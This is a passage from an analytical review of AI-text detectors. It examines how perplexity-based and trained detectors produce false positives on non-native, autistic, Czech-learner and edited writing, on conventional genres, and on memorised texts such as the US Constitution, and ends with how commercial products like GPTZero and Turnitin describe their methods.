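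Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. If the detectors' errors were independent, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most, because 0.61 to the seventh power is about 3%. Either some essays had features that led quite different methods to flag them, or the detectors used similar methods. Chambers and Kelley later tried a free online detector alongside OpenAI's classifier and got identical scores from both, to two decimal places, so separate products may not be independent tests.

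Liang and colleagues also measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. Earlier research had found that people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and constructions, and Liang and colleagues concluded that the detectors were penalizing this.

The same pattern appeared in academic writing. Among the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release, those by writers based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity. The p-value was 0.035, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3.5% of the time, and adjusting for the reviewers' ratings hardly changed it. This evidence is weaker than the essay results because a writer's country is only a rough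 guide to their first language, and because the test looked for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07, above the customary limit of 0.05. The comparison also measured only perplexity, so it doesn't show how often a detector would have flagged the abstracts.

The rewording experiment is more informative because it changes the wording but keeps the writer and the content the same. When ChatGPT gave the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, their perplexity rose and the share flagged fell by four-fifths. Only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays lowered their perplexity and made the detectors flag more than half of them.

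The result for the TOEFL essays is the more convincing of the two. ChatGPT had partly rewritten every altered essay, so a detector that flagged a simplified American essay may have correctly detected ChatGPT's phrasing. ChatGPT's involvement should also have made the detectors more likely to flag the TOEFL essays, but it made them less likely to. Word choice clearly affected the verdicts, though it may not account for the whole difference between the two groups.

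### What else differed between the two groups

The American pupils and the TOEFL candidates differed in more than their first language. They lived in different countries, answered different questions for different purposes, and were probably of different ages. Liang and colleagues call their samples relatively small and note that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was then four years old.

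Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, argues that writing conditions can make human text look machine-generated, because a rigid task narrows the choice of wording and editorial rules standardize the structure. An exam answer to a set question is a fairly rigid task, so part of the 56-point gap may come from the exam rather than the candidates' English. Kirichenko tested the general idea on Russian texts that language models wrote for the same tasks under different instructions. Changing the instructions shifted the scores on all four measures of machine-likeness, three in one direction and one in the other. This shows that scores can change when authorship stays the same, but it doesn't measure how much exam conditions affect the scores of human writers.

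A fairer comparison would have native and non-native speakers answer the same questions under the same conditions. The GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate schools, comes close to this. In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs the exam, built detectors that identified GRE essays written by ChatGPT with an accuracy close to 100%. They too measured perplexity with GPT-2. They found no evidence that the detectors were biased against non-native speakers.

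The GRE detectors were trained classifiers, which can learn from the exam's own essays how non-native candidates write, whereas a fixed perplexity threshold cannot. The study therefore shows that a detector for one exam, with known questions and plenty of labelled essays, can avoid the bias. It is much weaker evidence about a general-purpose detector that a teacher uses on an essay from an unfamiliar course. ETS also has a stake in the result because it has to protect its exams from cheating.

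### Binoculars on learners' essays

Binoculars, which divides a text's log-perplexity by the level expected from a second model, has also done well on second-language writing. Hans and colleagues tested it on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners of English get help with academic writing. They used two versions of each essay, the original and one with corrected grammar. Binoculars was 99.67% accurate on both. People wrote all of the essays, so it wrongly flagged about one in 300. Its scores for the two versions had almost the same distribution.

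In theory, the division could protect writers with a limited vocabulary. Suppose simple wording lowers an essay's log-perplexity from 3.0 to 2.4. It also makes the context easier to continue, which lowers the log cross-perplexity, the expected level. If that also falls from 3.0 to 2.4, the score stays at 1 and the essay passes. But if it falls only to 2.8, the score is 2.4/2.8, or about 0.86, and the essay is flagged because that is below the threshold of 0.901. The result on EssayForum suggests that the expected level usually falls far enough.

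Hans and colleagues contrast their result with that of commercial detectors on the TOEFL essays, for which they report false positive rates of 48% to 76%. But the two tests used different essays, and the EssayForum test had no native speakers for comparison. It also changed grammar, whereas Liang and colleagues had changed vocabulary. A detector unaffected by grammar correction could still be sensitive to a narrow choice of words.

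### Limited vocabulary and grammatical errors

A study of Czech shows that grammar and vocabulary can affect perplexity in opposite ways. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) compared 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by native schoolchildren. It also compared two small groups of more advanced writers, proficient learners and native speakers aged 16 to 18, and rescored the English essays from the 2023 study.

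Their scoring model was Llama 3.2 1B, a base model that handles Czech better than GPT-2 does. They ignored the first 50 tokens of each essay, where the model has little context. The spread in the table is the standard deviation.

| Essays | Number | Mean log-perplexity | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, learners | 450 | 3.48 | 0.57 |
| Czech, native schoolchildren | 450 | 3.19 | 0.49 |
| Czech, proficient learners | 29 | 2.97 | 0.36 |
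| Czech, native speakers aged 16–18 | 29 | 2.85 | 0.22 |
| English, TOEFL | 91 | 2.50 | 0.39 |
| English, US eighth grade | 88 | 2.99 | 0.44 |

In Czech, the learners' essays were less predictable than the native speakers', the reverse of the English result. The difference between the two small groups was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Rescoring the English essays reproduced the original pattern, so the lower perplexity of the TOEFL essays was not specific to GPT-2.

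Al Ali and colleagues attribute the reversal to two features of learners' writing. Learners with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common words, which makes their text more predictable. Their grammar and spelling mistakes have the opposite effect, because the scoring model usually assigns them low probability. When the researchers looked at individual tokens, they found that misspelling a word lowered the probability of its tokens.

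A learner's more common words can lower average surprisal while misspellings raise it, so the two effects can cancel out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a native speaker's passage has 20 tokens and a total surprisal of 60 bits, or 3 bits per token. A learner writes the same passage but uses a more common word in three places, lowering the total by 4 bits each time. The total is now 48 bits and the average is 2.4. The learner then misspells a word, and the scoring model splits the unfamiliar spelling into smaller pieces, which adds two tokens and 18 bits. The total rises to 66 bits over 22 tokens, and the average returns to 3. A second misspelling that added the same amounts would raise the average to 3.5.

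Czech words change form more often than English words, so learners have more chances to make such mistakes. The researchers use this to explain why errors outweigh vocabulary in Czech but not in English. Their explanation is plausible, though two languages are too few to establish it. It also fits the comparison between levels, in which the proficient learners, who made fewer mistakes, had much lower log-perplexity than the larger group of learners.

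Age or skill seems to matter about as much as first language. Among native Czech speakers, the older writers averaged 0.34 lower than the younger group, which is more than the 0.29 gap between learners and native schoolchildren. If the same is true in English, the TOEFL candidates' greater age may explain some of the gap between them and the eighth-graders.

### From averages to false positives

Log-perplexity roughly follows a bell curve, so these averages and spreads give an estimate of what a simple threshold would do. Suppose it flags 5% of the American essays. In a bell curve, 5% of values are more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold would be

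2.99 − 1.645 × 0.44 ≈ 2.27

A log-perplexity threshold that flags about 5% of the American essays is only 0.6 standard deviations below the TOEFL average, so it would flag about 27% of the TOEFL essays. The seven detectors in the 2023 study also flagged about 5% of the American essays, but 61% of the TOEFL essays. The detectors may have used more than log-perplexity, or their scoring models may have separated the two groups more sharply than Llama did.

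The same calculation for Czech gives a threshold of 2.38, which would flag 5% of the native schoolchildren's essays and about 3% of the learners'. Among the advanced writers, a threshold that flags 5% of the native speakers' essays would flag about 9% of the learners'. The learners' average is higher, but their scores are more spread out, so more of them fall at the low end. The 9% estimate is very rough, with only 29 essays in each group. It still shows why comparing averages isn't enough to judge whether a detector is fair, because false positives come from the most predictable essays in a group.

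Al Ali and colleagues also measured false positives directly, with three detectors that don't use a simple perplexity threshold. These were a classifier based on word frequencies, a Czech language model trained further on labelled texts, and a commercial product called Plagramme.

| Detector | Learners | Native schoolchildren | Proficient learners | Native speakers aged 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
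| Word-frequency classifier | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Trained Czech model | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |

None of the detectors consistently flagged learners more often than native speakers. Plagramme's 3.5% is one essay out of 29. The two detectors the researchers trained flagged advanced writers, both learners and native speakers, far more often than other writers, which again suggests that skill or age can matter more than first language.

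An earlier version of the trained Czech model appeared to be biased against learners, flagging 48% of their essays and only 28% of the native schoolchildren's. The researchers traced the difference to non-breaking spaces, invisible formatting characters that happened to occur in the native essays. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the model flagged about 58% of the native essays, and the apparent bias reversed. They then retrained the model with random formatting noise, which gave the figures in the table. Differences in how two collections were typed or stored can therefore be mistaken for differences between two groups of writers.

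Plagramme also processed the English essays from the 2023 study. It flagged none of the American essays and 23% of the TOEFL ones, although its scores hardly varied with log-perplexity. It showed no such pattern in Czech. The earlier detectors did worse, with the best flagging 48% of the TOEFL essays, but Plagramme still falsely accused about one in four TOEFL candidates.

### What professional editing changes

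Professional editing is another way to change a text while keeping its writer and content. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, took 135,389 documents that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing service between 2018 and 2025 and compared each with the version a native-speaking editor returned. Just over half came from the academic editing service and 38% from the one for admissions documents. In the typical document, the editor's additions and deletions came to 17.5% of the original text. The company let editors use AI tools to catch mechanical errors such as wrong punctuation, but not to rewrite.

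Of these documents, 104,752 dated from 2018 to 2022. Park and colleagues treated them as human-written and counted every flag as a false positive. They tested 13 detectors, and the table shows eight of them.

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR (trained classifier) | 88.3% | 86.4% |
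| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DivEye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These rates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100% on the same documents, but much of the range comes from the thresholds. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without calibrating the threshold on human text. For log-likelihood, 0.5 corresponds to an average of −5 per token under their formula. With natural logarithms, this means the detector flags any text with a perplexity below e^5, or about 148. The human-written research abstracts in Tarım and Onan's study averaged 43 under GPT-2. A threshold of 148 would flag almost any fluent English prose, whoever wrote it, so the 99.8% rate is not evidence about non-native writers.

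The log-rank threshold was just as loose. It flagged any text whose tokens had a typical rank better than about 245 among the scoring model's predictions, which included 100% of the documents. Fast-DetectGPT's threshold was zero, which is about the average score Bao and colleagues found for human news articles. A threshold in the middle of the human range is bound to produce many false positives, so a rate of 25% is not surprising.

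The 0% for Binoculars is unreliable for a different reason. Binoculars treats a low ratio as a sign of machine text, but the conversion formula printed in Park and colleagues' paper gives higher machine scores to higher ratios and flags ratios above 1. If they used the formula as printed, their scores were reversed. The average converted score of 0.384 would then correspond to a ratio of about 0.905, just above Hans and colleagues' threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars' own rule might have flagged many of these documents. If the reversed sign is only a misprint, the average ratio would be about 1.09, and a rate near zero would make sense. Until someone checks which formula was used, the 0% is poor evidence that Binoculars is safe for non-native writers.

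Comparing each document before and after editing is more useful, because the document is its own control. Editing made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flag more documents and made MAGE flag fewer. Simple statistics, such as log-likelihood and entropy, also became more typical of machine text on average. This fits the Czech findings, since editors remove the mistakes that make learners' writing harder to predict. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 among the least-edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 among the most-edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained no more than about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes, so it poorly predicts how a particular manuscript's score will change.

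Even the changes in false positives depend partly on the thresholds. A detector that already flags 99.8% of documents can flag at most another 0.2%, however much the scores shift.

The study can't show whether detectors treat non-native academics worse than native ones, because it included no documents by native authors. Some of its figures are also inconsistent. For the same documents and period, the paper gives RADAR's false positive rate as 88% in one place and 76% in another. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which supplied the documents and, as an editing company, has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited writing.

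### Autistic writers

Chambers and Kelley collect several accounts from autistic people who say that detectors and teachers mistake their writing for a machine's. A university professor, accused of using AI to write emails, attributed the accusation to being autistic. A student whose professor had falsely accused her described her writing as "formulaic". Two researchers, Gegg-Harrison and Quarterman, ran their own writing through several popular detectors, got far more false positives than the makers advertised, and suggested that their neurodivergence might be a factor. These accounts show that such accusations happen, but they can't show that autistic writers face them more often than other people do.

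Chambers and Kelley tried to measure this with 59,947 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar long, first-person posts about personal matters. They kept one post per user and excluded posts under 1,000 characters. From the general group, they also removed anyone who had posted in the autism forums and any post that mentioned autism. They then ran every remaining post through OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier and counted those with a machine probability above 0.5.

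The classifier flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for length, perplexity, burstiness and other features, Chambers and Kelley found that the odds of a flag were 1.25 times as high for the autism forums. Posts in those forums were shorter on average, and the classifier flagged short posts more often, so they repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% for the autism forums and 1.2% for the others, and the odds ratio rose to 1.50. The difference was four posts in 1,000 in the first test and five in the second.

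Perplexity and burstiness don't explain the difference. Both were about equal in the two groups and, if anything, slightly higher in the autism forums. Burstiness, which the researchers calculated from sentence lengths, had no significant effect on the classifier's output in either test. Low perplexity was associated with more flags in the first test, but not once all the posts were the same length. The classifier learned from labelled examples and doesn't apply a perplexity threshold, so it may have picked up some other feature of the posts that nobody has yet identified.

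The forums also give only a rough idea of who is autistic, since anyone can post in them and many autistic people post elsewhere. Chambers and Kelley reason that this mixing should hide part of any real difference, so the true gap may be larger. That is a fair account of the mixing, but the two groups also wrote about different subjects, which could have widened or narrowed the gap. Most posts dated from after 2010 and some from as late as 2024, so a few may contain machine-generated text. The study tested one classifier from 2019 on informal posts, so its result can't be carried over to a current detector judging a student's essay.

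The choice of text may matter more than how either group writes. Chambers and Kelley used an OpenAI classifier, which flagged under 2% of Reddit posts. In the editing study, Park and colleagues used a version of the same classifier with the same cut-off of 0.5, and it flagged 93% of the documents. Non-native English alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Genre probably contributes, and differences in how the two teams ran the classifier may also contribute.

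Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers reported that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. These accusations could have come from a teacher's own suspicion as easily as from a detector's score.

### Where the bias has been shown

The bias is clearest when detectors available in early 2023 are applied to essays by learners of English, especially Chinese TOEFL candidates. At least one later commercial detector showed the same bias at a lower rate. Both results come from the same 91 essays and the same unmatched comparison group, so the later result shows that the bias outlasted the first detectors, but not that it extends to other writers. *Who Writes What* (2025), which examined how authors' characteristics affect open-source detectors, also relied mostly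 on essays by Asian learners of English. Speakers of European, African or other languages may make different mistakes and have a different command of English vocabulary.

According to *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), audits have repeatedly found higher false positive rates for non-native English writers. The paper attributes this to detectors largely measuring how typical a text is, and argues that trained classifiers do little more than likelihood-based detectors. If so, the bias would be hard to remove by switching from one kind of detector to the other. The GRE study is evidence, however, that training on the right essays can help.

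Text length may also matter. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, reported that its detector's false positive rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. Turnitin was assessing its own product, but the result is consistent with scores being noisy on short texts.

The EssayForum evidence on Binoculars is favourable, but it lacks a comparison group of native speakers. In Czech, no detector tested so far has shown a consistent bias against learners, and the higher log-perplexity of their writing would tend to protect them from a simple perplexity threshold. Results from two languages don't establish what happens in others, so a detector's record in English is no guide to its fairness in languages such as Turkish or Finnish, where words change form even more than in Czech.

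No study has yet measured false positives in English across the whole range from beginners to near-native writers. If vocabulary and errors work as Al Ali and colleagues suggest, the people most at risk from a perplexity threshold are learners who write correctly with a small stock of common words and phrases. Beginners would be at less risk because their mistakes make their writing unpredictable, and the most accomplished writers because they have more words to choose from. Learners who run their essays through a grammar checker could also be at risk, because the checker removes mistakes without changing the vocabulary. Researchers could test this by correcting only the grammar in one copy of each essay, widening only the vocabulary in another, and scoring both with the same detectors.

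## How do topic, genre and famous passages change the score?

Perplexity depends on the kind of text as well as on the writer. The same person may write a predictable thesis abstract and an unpredictable letter. A detector that uses the same threshold for both is more likely to flag the abstract.

### Why conventional genres score low

The average surprisal of human text is the uncertainty in human writing itself plus the extra surprisal from the scoring model's errors, and genre affects both.

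Genre conventions make words easier to predict. Encyclopedia entries tend to open with a name, dates and an occupation, manuals repeat phrases such as "press and hold", and contracts reuse whole clauses. Suppose that after "The aim of this thesis is to", students choose equally often among "analyse", "describe", "examine" and "compare". For a model that has learned this pattern, the verb carries 2 bits of information on average. After "Yesterday my sister decided to", 64 verbs might be equally likely, in which case the verb would carry 6 bits.

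The model's errors also shrink in genres that are common in its training data, and conventional genres repeat the same wording. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured this repetition in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They counted how many seven-word sequences in held-out documents also appeared in the training portion. The average was 33% for Wikipedia, 41% for biomedical papers and 62% for legal texts. At that rate, a 200-word legal passage would share about 120 of its 194 sequences with the training text. The figures also depend on how much of each genre the Pile contains, and quotations from statutes and earlier rulings probably raise the legal one.

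### Moving a threshold to another genre

The Czech study of learners' essays also covered several other genres, all scored with the same Llama model. Its main collection consists mostly of newspapers and magazines, with some books. The human texts in it have an average log-perplexity of 3.30, and GPT-4o's imitations average 2.14. A simple threshold is the midpoint:

(2.14 + 3.30) / 2 = 2.72

If the scores follow a bell curve, this threshold flags about 98% of the machine texts and 2% of the human ones. Al Ali and colleagues also scored thesis abstracts from Charles University in Prague, published in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. These average 2.34, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The threshold is therefore above their average by

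(2.72 − 2.34) / 0.36 ≈ 1.06 standard deviations

About 85% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the detector would flag about 85% of the abstracts. The table shows the same calculation for two more genres, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Czech texts | Human | GPT-4o | Human texts flagged at 2.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and books | 3.30 (0.27) | 2.14 (0.29) | 2% |
| Online news | 2.82 (0.36) | 1.89 (0.18) | 39% |
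| Wikipedia | 2.40 (0.30) | 1.67 (0.20) | 86% |
| Thesis abstracts | 2.34 (0.36) | not tested | 85% |

Al Ali and colleagues think Wikipedia and online news score low because the Llama model was trained on similar text. Their data can't separate this effect from the effect of genre conventions. The order of genres may also change with the scoring model. Under GPT-2 models, for example, English research abstracts were much less predictable than Wikipedia articles, although the models also had less context for the abstracts.

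Abstracts from 2023 to 2025 average 2.33, almost the same as the older ones. Someone who scored only the recent abstracts could have mistaken the low average for a sign of chatbot use.

Detectors that don't calculate perplexity can have the same problem. The study's word-frequency classifier, built from the press and book collection, flagged 80% of the older abstracts. The trained Czech model flagged 35%, and the commercial detector Plagramme flagged 4%.

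### What a separate threshold for each genre would repair

The obvious remedy is to set the threshold using texts of the same kind. *HowkGPT* (2023) took a step in this direction for university homework by calculating perplexity scores for known answers in advance and using them to classify new ones. It also examined how the results varied with the type of knowledge a question required and whether the question involved mathematics or code.

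The Czech averages give an idea of the benefit. Each threshold in the table starts midway between the genre's human and machine averages and is then lowered until only 1% of human texts fall below it.

| Czech texts | Midpoint | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught | Machine texts caught if only 1% of human texts are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and books | 2.72 | 2% | 98% | 97% |
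| Online news | 2.36 | 10% | over 99% | 70% |
| Wikipedia | 2.04 | 11% | 97% | 56% |

Calibration cuts the false positive rate on Wikipedia from 86% to 11%. But the human and machine averages are still only 0.73 apart there, compared with 1.16 in the press collection, so a threshold strict enough to protect human authors misses almost half of the machine-generated articles. These percentages are estimates from fitted curves, and the 1% figures are the least certain because they depend on the curves' tails.

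A threshold of about 1.50 would reduce false positives on the abstracts to 1%. The study has no machine-generated abstracts, so it can't show how many of them that threshold would catch.

A genre threshold also requires the user to know the genre, and a single document may mix several. A lab report, for example, can contain a standard list of methods followed by a speculative discussion. Within a genre, the same threshold applies to common and obscure subjects, and to writers with small and large vocabularies. A famous quotation in an essay would have low perplexity whatever threshold the detector used for essays.

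### Unusual subjects and technical terms

An unusual subject can raise perplexity whether a person or a model writes about it, as in GPT-4's paragraph about the capybara astrophysicist. Hans and colleagues gave Binoculars random sequences of tokens as an extreme case. The sequences scored about 1.35 on average, compared with about 1 for human writing, so the detector confidently labelled them as human even though no person had written them. A language model would also be very unlikely to produce such sequences.

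Technical terms have a less consistent effect. Suppose a scoring model splits "thrombocytopenia" into four tokens, with surprisals of 13, 2, 0.5 and 0.5 bits. The word averages 4 bits per token, which raises the score of a text that otherwise averages 3. When the word appears again, it is already in the model's context, and its four tokens might have a total surprisal of only 4 bits. The two uses together average 20/8 = 2.5 bits per token, which lowers the score. A text that uses many terms once each can therefore look more human than one that repeats a few, and a highly technical abstract can still have low perplexity.

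Biomedical answers were difficult for all the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested. Their measure of peaks in entropy, RelPPR, had an AUROC of 0.97 on answers to general questions but only 0.56 on answers to biomedical research questions. The best result on the biomedical set was 0.70, from entropy alone.

Wang and colleagues suggest that specialised terms make entropy in human answers fluctuate much as it does in machine text. For example, entropy may be very high before the first token of "thrombocytopenia" and close to zero before the rest, creating a sharp peak. RelPPR counts such peaks as evidence of a machine, whereas a perplexity detector would count the surprising first token as evidence of a person. Wang and colleagues warn that technical writers may face more false positives but don't report a false positive rate for the biomedical answers.

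The answers were also very short, at about 33 tokens, compared with 170 to 200 in most of the other collections. A rough calculation can estimate how much of the drop might be due to length. If human and machine scores overlap only because of random noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, cutting a text from 200 tokens to 33 would reduce the separation between the scores to √(33/200), or about 41% of its original size. The table compares the AUROC predicted by this calculation with the actual result.

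| Measure | Average on the other six collections | Predicted at 33 tokens | Biomedical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelPPR | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Length could account for nearly all of the drop for likelihood, and for entropy it predicts an even larger drop than the one observed. RelPPR did much worse than length alone predicts, which fits the idea that technical terms create misleading peaks. Longer biomedical texts would be a better test.

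### Why famous passages look machine-written

Training adjusts a model to give higher probabilities to the text it processes. If a passage appears many times in the training data with the same wording, the model can memorise it and predict nearly every word. In July 2023, news outlets reported that several detectors had flagged the US Constitution as machine-generated. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) attributes these results to how often the text appears in training data and how faithfully people reproduce it.

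Emi found the same pattern when GPT-2 scored the Declaration of Independence. Perplexity was low throughout, so burstiness was low too. Perplexity was lowest in the first sentence, which people quote most often.

Comparing a text with a second model's predictions, as Binoculars does, doesn't necessarily stop a memorised passage from looking machine-generated. Suppose the same model fills both roles in Binoculars. At some position in the passage, it gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 16 words. The correct word has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, but the expected surprisal is 0.87 bits, because each of the unlikely words would be very surprising. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.17, far below the threshold of 0.901. A text that nearly always uses the model's most probable word therefore looks machine-generated even after the correction.

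Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on 11 famous or potentially memorised texts. Three fell on the machine side of the threshold, and the Constitution had the lowest score. The table shows six of the texts.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Binoculars score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | machine |
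| Excerpt from the *Cosmos* series | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | human |

Memorisation is a good explanation for the first two results but a weak one for *Cosmos*. That excerpt was about as hard for the model to predict as many of the texts that passed, and Binoculars flagged it only because the expected surprisal was even higher. A perplexity threshold anywhere between 1.12 and 2.39 would have flagged only the Constitution, the speech and "Blowin' in the Wind".

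Both songs in the table are by Bob Dylan, who never released "To Fall in Love with You". The large difference in log-perplexity suggests that the model had memorised the famous song, although the refrain would make its later verses easier to predict even if it had not. The Dickens chapter has one of the best-known openings in English, but people rarely quote the rest, and the chapter as a whole was not especially predictable.

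Hans and colleagues reply that flagging memorised text is consistent with what their detector measures, because a language model is likely to produce the Constitution even though people wrote it. They consider this result acceptable, or even useful, for finding plagiarism, but undesirable for removing machine-generated text from a training collection. Their reply is reasonable as a description of the score, but "machine-generated" is still an incorrect label for the Constitution's origin.

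### Does training affect ordinary pages too?

Emi argues that the problem extends well beyond famous documents. He writes that perplexity detectors also often mistake Wikipedia articles and other web pages for machine text, because models train on those pages. He gives no error rates.

Research on membership inference provides measurements. This is the attempt to work out from a model's probabilities whether a particular text was in its training data. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that, under idealised conditions, the best statistic for this task is also the best one for detecting machine text:

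probability of the text under the model / probability of the text in human writing

The proof assumes a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly. In practice, the same methods still tended to do well at both tasks. Binoculars had the highest average on each task among the 15 methods that Koike and colleagues tested.

Training on a single ordinary page, however, has little effect on its perplexity. Duan and colleagues compared training pages with unseen pages from the same sources, using Pythia models trained for about one pass over a deduplicated version of the Pile. The AUROC here is the chance that a random training page has lower perplexity than a random unseen one. Even for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, it was only 0.516 for both web pages and Wikipedia articles. Koike and colleagues used Pythia models trained on the original Pile, which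 includes duplicates, and the largest reached 0.527 on web pages and 0.565 on Wikipedia.

If the scores for training and unseen pages follow bell curves of equal width, these figures imply rough false positive rates. An AUROC of 0.565 means training pages score about 0.23 standard deviations lower on average than unseen pages. A threshold that flags 5% of unseen Wikipedia articles would then flag about 8% of those in the training data. With an AUROC of 0.516, it would flag only about 5.6%. Binoculars was somewhat more sensitive, with an AUROC of 0.606 on Wikipedia for the largest model, which corresponds to an increase from 5% to about 10%.

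Such tests measure only the effect of training on a particular page. Training on thousands of similar pages also makes unseen articles more predictable. That broader exposure and the genre's conventions are more likely than memorisation of individual articles to explain Wikipedia's low scores.

Machine text also tends to be more predictable to a scoring model than pages that model was trained on. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, used GPT-Neo to compare Wikipedia articles from its training data with passages by other models. Text from Llama 3.1 had lower perplexity than the training articles in about 80% of pairs, and text from GPT-3.5 did in about 61%.

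Repetition in the training data makes a bigger difference. Duan and colleagues found that training pages became steadily easier to identify as models made more passes over the same data. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) found that passages repeated more often in the Pile tended to have lower perplexity under two other models. Neither model was explicitly trained on the Pile, but their training data may have included the same passages from other sources. Some of those passages may also have been predictable regardless of repetition, as standard legal notices are.

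More powerful tests can find traces of training that perplexity alone misses. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models for comparison, which an ordinary detector doesn't do, but the AUROC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Their models had at most a billion parameters, and Duan and colleagues found that the effect tends to grow with model size. Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on the largest commercial models because they don't know which pages were in the training data.

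## Do today's commercial detectors still rely on these signals?

Most of the detectors covered so far are open, so anyone can read their formulas, but schools and publishers often use commercial products. GPTZero, Pangram and Turnitin all now describe their detectors as trained classifiers, which don't need a perplexity threshold. The companies keep the details secret, so outsiders can only infer how much predictability still matters from how the detectors behave.

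### GPTZero's change of method

GPTZero built its first detector on perplexity and burstiness. On a help page dated July 24, 2026, GPTZero states that it stopped using both in autumn 2023, when it moved to "a deep-learning based architecture". But in a version of that page dated September 11, 2025, GPTZero still described both in the present tense as part of its detector.

Tian's article contains the same contradiction on a single page. According to a note at the top, the company stopped using both signals in autumn 2023, but the text below still lists them among seven "indicators" in its upgraded model. The company most likely added the note without updating the old text. In an audit of detector versions from June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI also described GPTZero as still relying on perplexity and burstiness.

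The company's technical report, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), supports the newer account. It describes a neural network trained on about 28 million labelled documents, more than half of them news articles. The report mentions perplexity when it surveys other detectors, when it compares GPTZero with some of them, and in stress tests that swap words in machine text without raising its perplexity much, so that the text stays fluent. It doesn't list perplexity among the detector's inputs. However, the report keeps the architecture secret and gives no date for the change, so it can't fully confirm the help page.

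The network sorts documents into three classes: human, AI and mixed. It divides the AI class further into text that a model generated, human text that a model polished, and machine text that a model then paraphrased. It also scores each sentence, and it learns both tasks together by minimizing

total loss = document loss + α × sentence loss

where α sets how much the sentence scores count. The mixed class removes an ambiguity in two-class detectors, where a score of 50% can mean that half the text is machine-generated or that the detector is only half sure about all of it. After scoring, the software changes low-confidence AI and mixed verdicts to human to reduce false accusations.

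### What Pangram and Turnitin disclose

Pangram also uses a trained neural network. Emi explains this choice by citing perplexity's problems with memorised passages and second-language writing. He adds that scores depend on the scoring model, that companies don't always reveal their models' token probabilities, and that a perplexity detector can't improve by seeing more data. The last point is slightly overstated, because more human texts would help set a better threshold, although the formula would stay the same.

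Emi writes that Pangram's false positive rate fell from 2% to 0.01% as its classifier was trained on more human text. His article doesn't test the two approaches side by side, and Pangram benefits commercially if customers distrust its competitors' methods.

Of the three companies, Turnitin gives the explanation closest to the original idea. In its current FAQ, the company says that language models tend to pick highly probable words, that human writing is more "inconsistent and idiosyncratic", and that its classifiers learn "to detect these differences in word probability". This could mean that the detector takes a language model's probabilities as input, or it could be a simplified account of what a classifier learns from examples. The explanation refers to GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so it may be older than the current detector.

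Turnitin says its model gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1 and labels sentences above a threshold as AI. The document's score is the percentage of sentences with that label, and Turnitin hides scores below 20% because false positives are more likely there. Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection Capabilities* describes overlapping segments of five to ten sentences, which let the model score each sentence in context. In October 2026, the company changed the model's architecture for English to locate more accurately where human and machine text meet.

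Turnitin says it keeps false positives under 1%, and that before each update it tests the detector on 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. To keep that rate low, it accepts missing more machine-generated text, so a document scored at 50% could be as much as 65% machine-generated. It also warns that the detector may wrongly flag writing that repeats itself or has little structural variation. A detector based on perplexity and burstiness would tend to flag the same kinds of writing, but this doesn't show that Turnitin measures either one.

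### How a trained classifier differs

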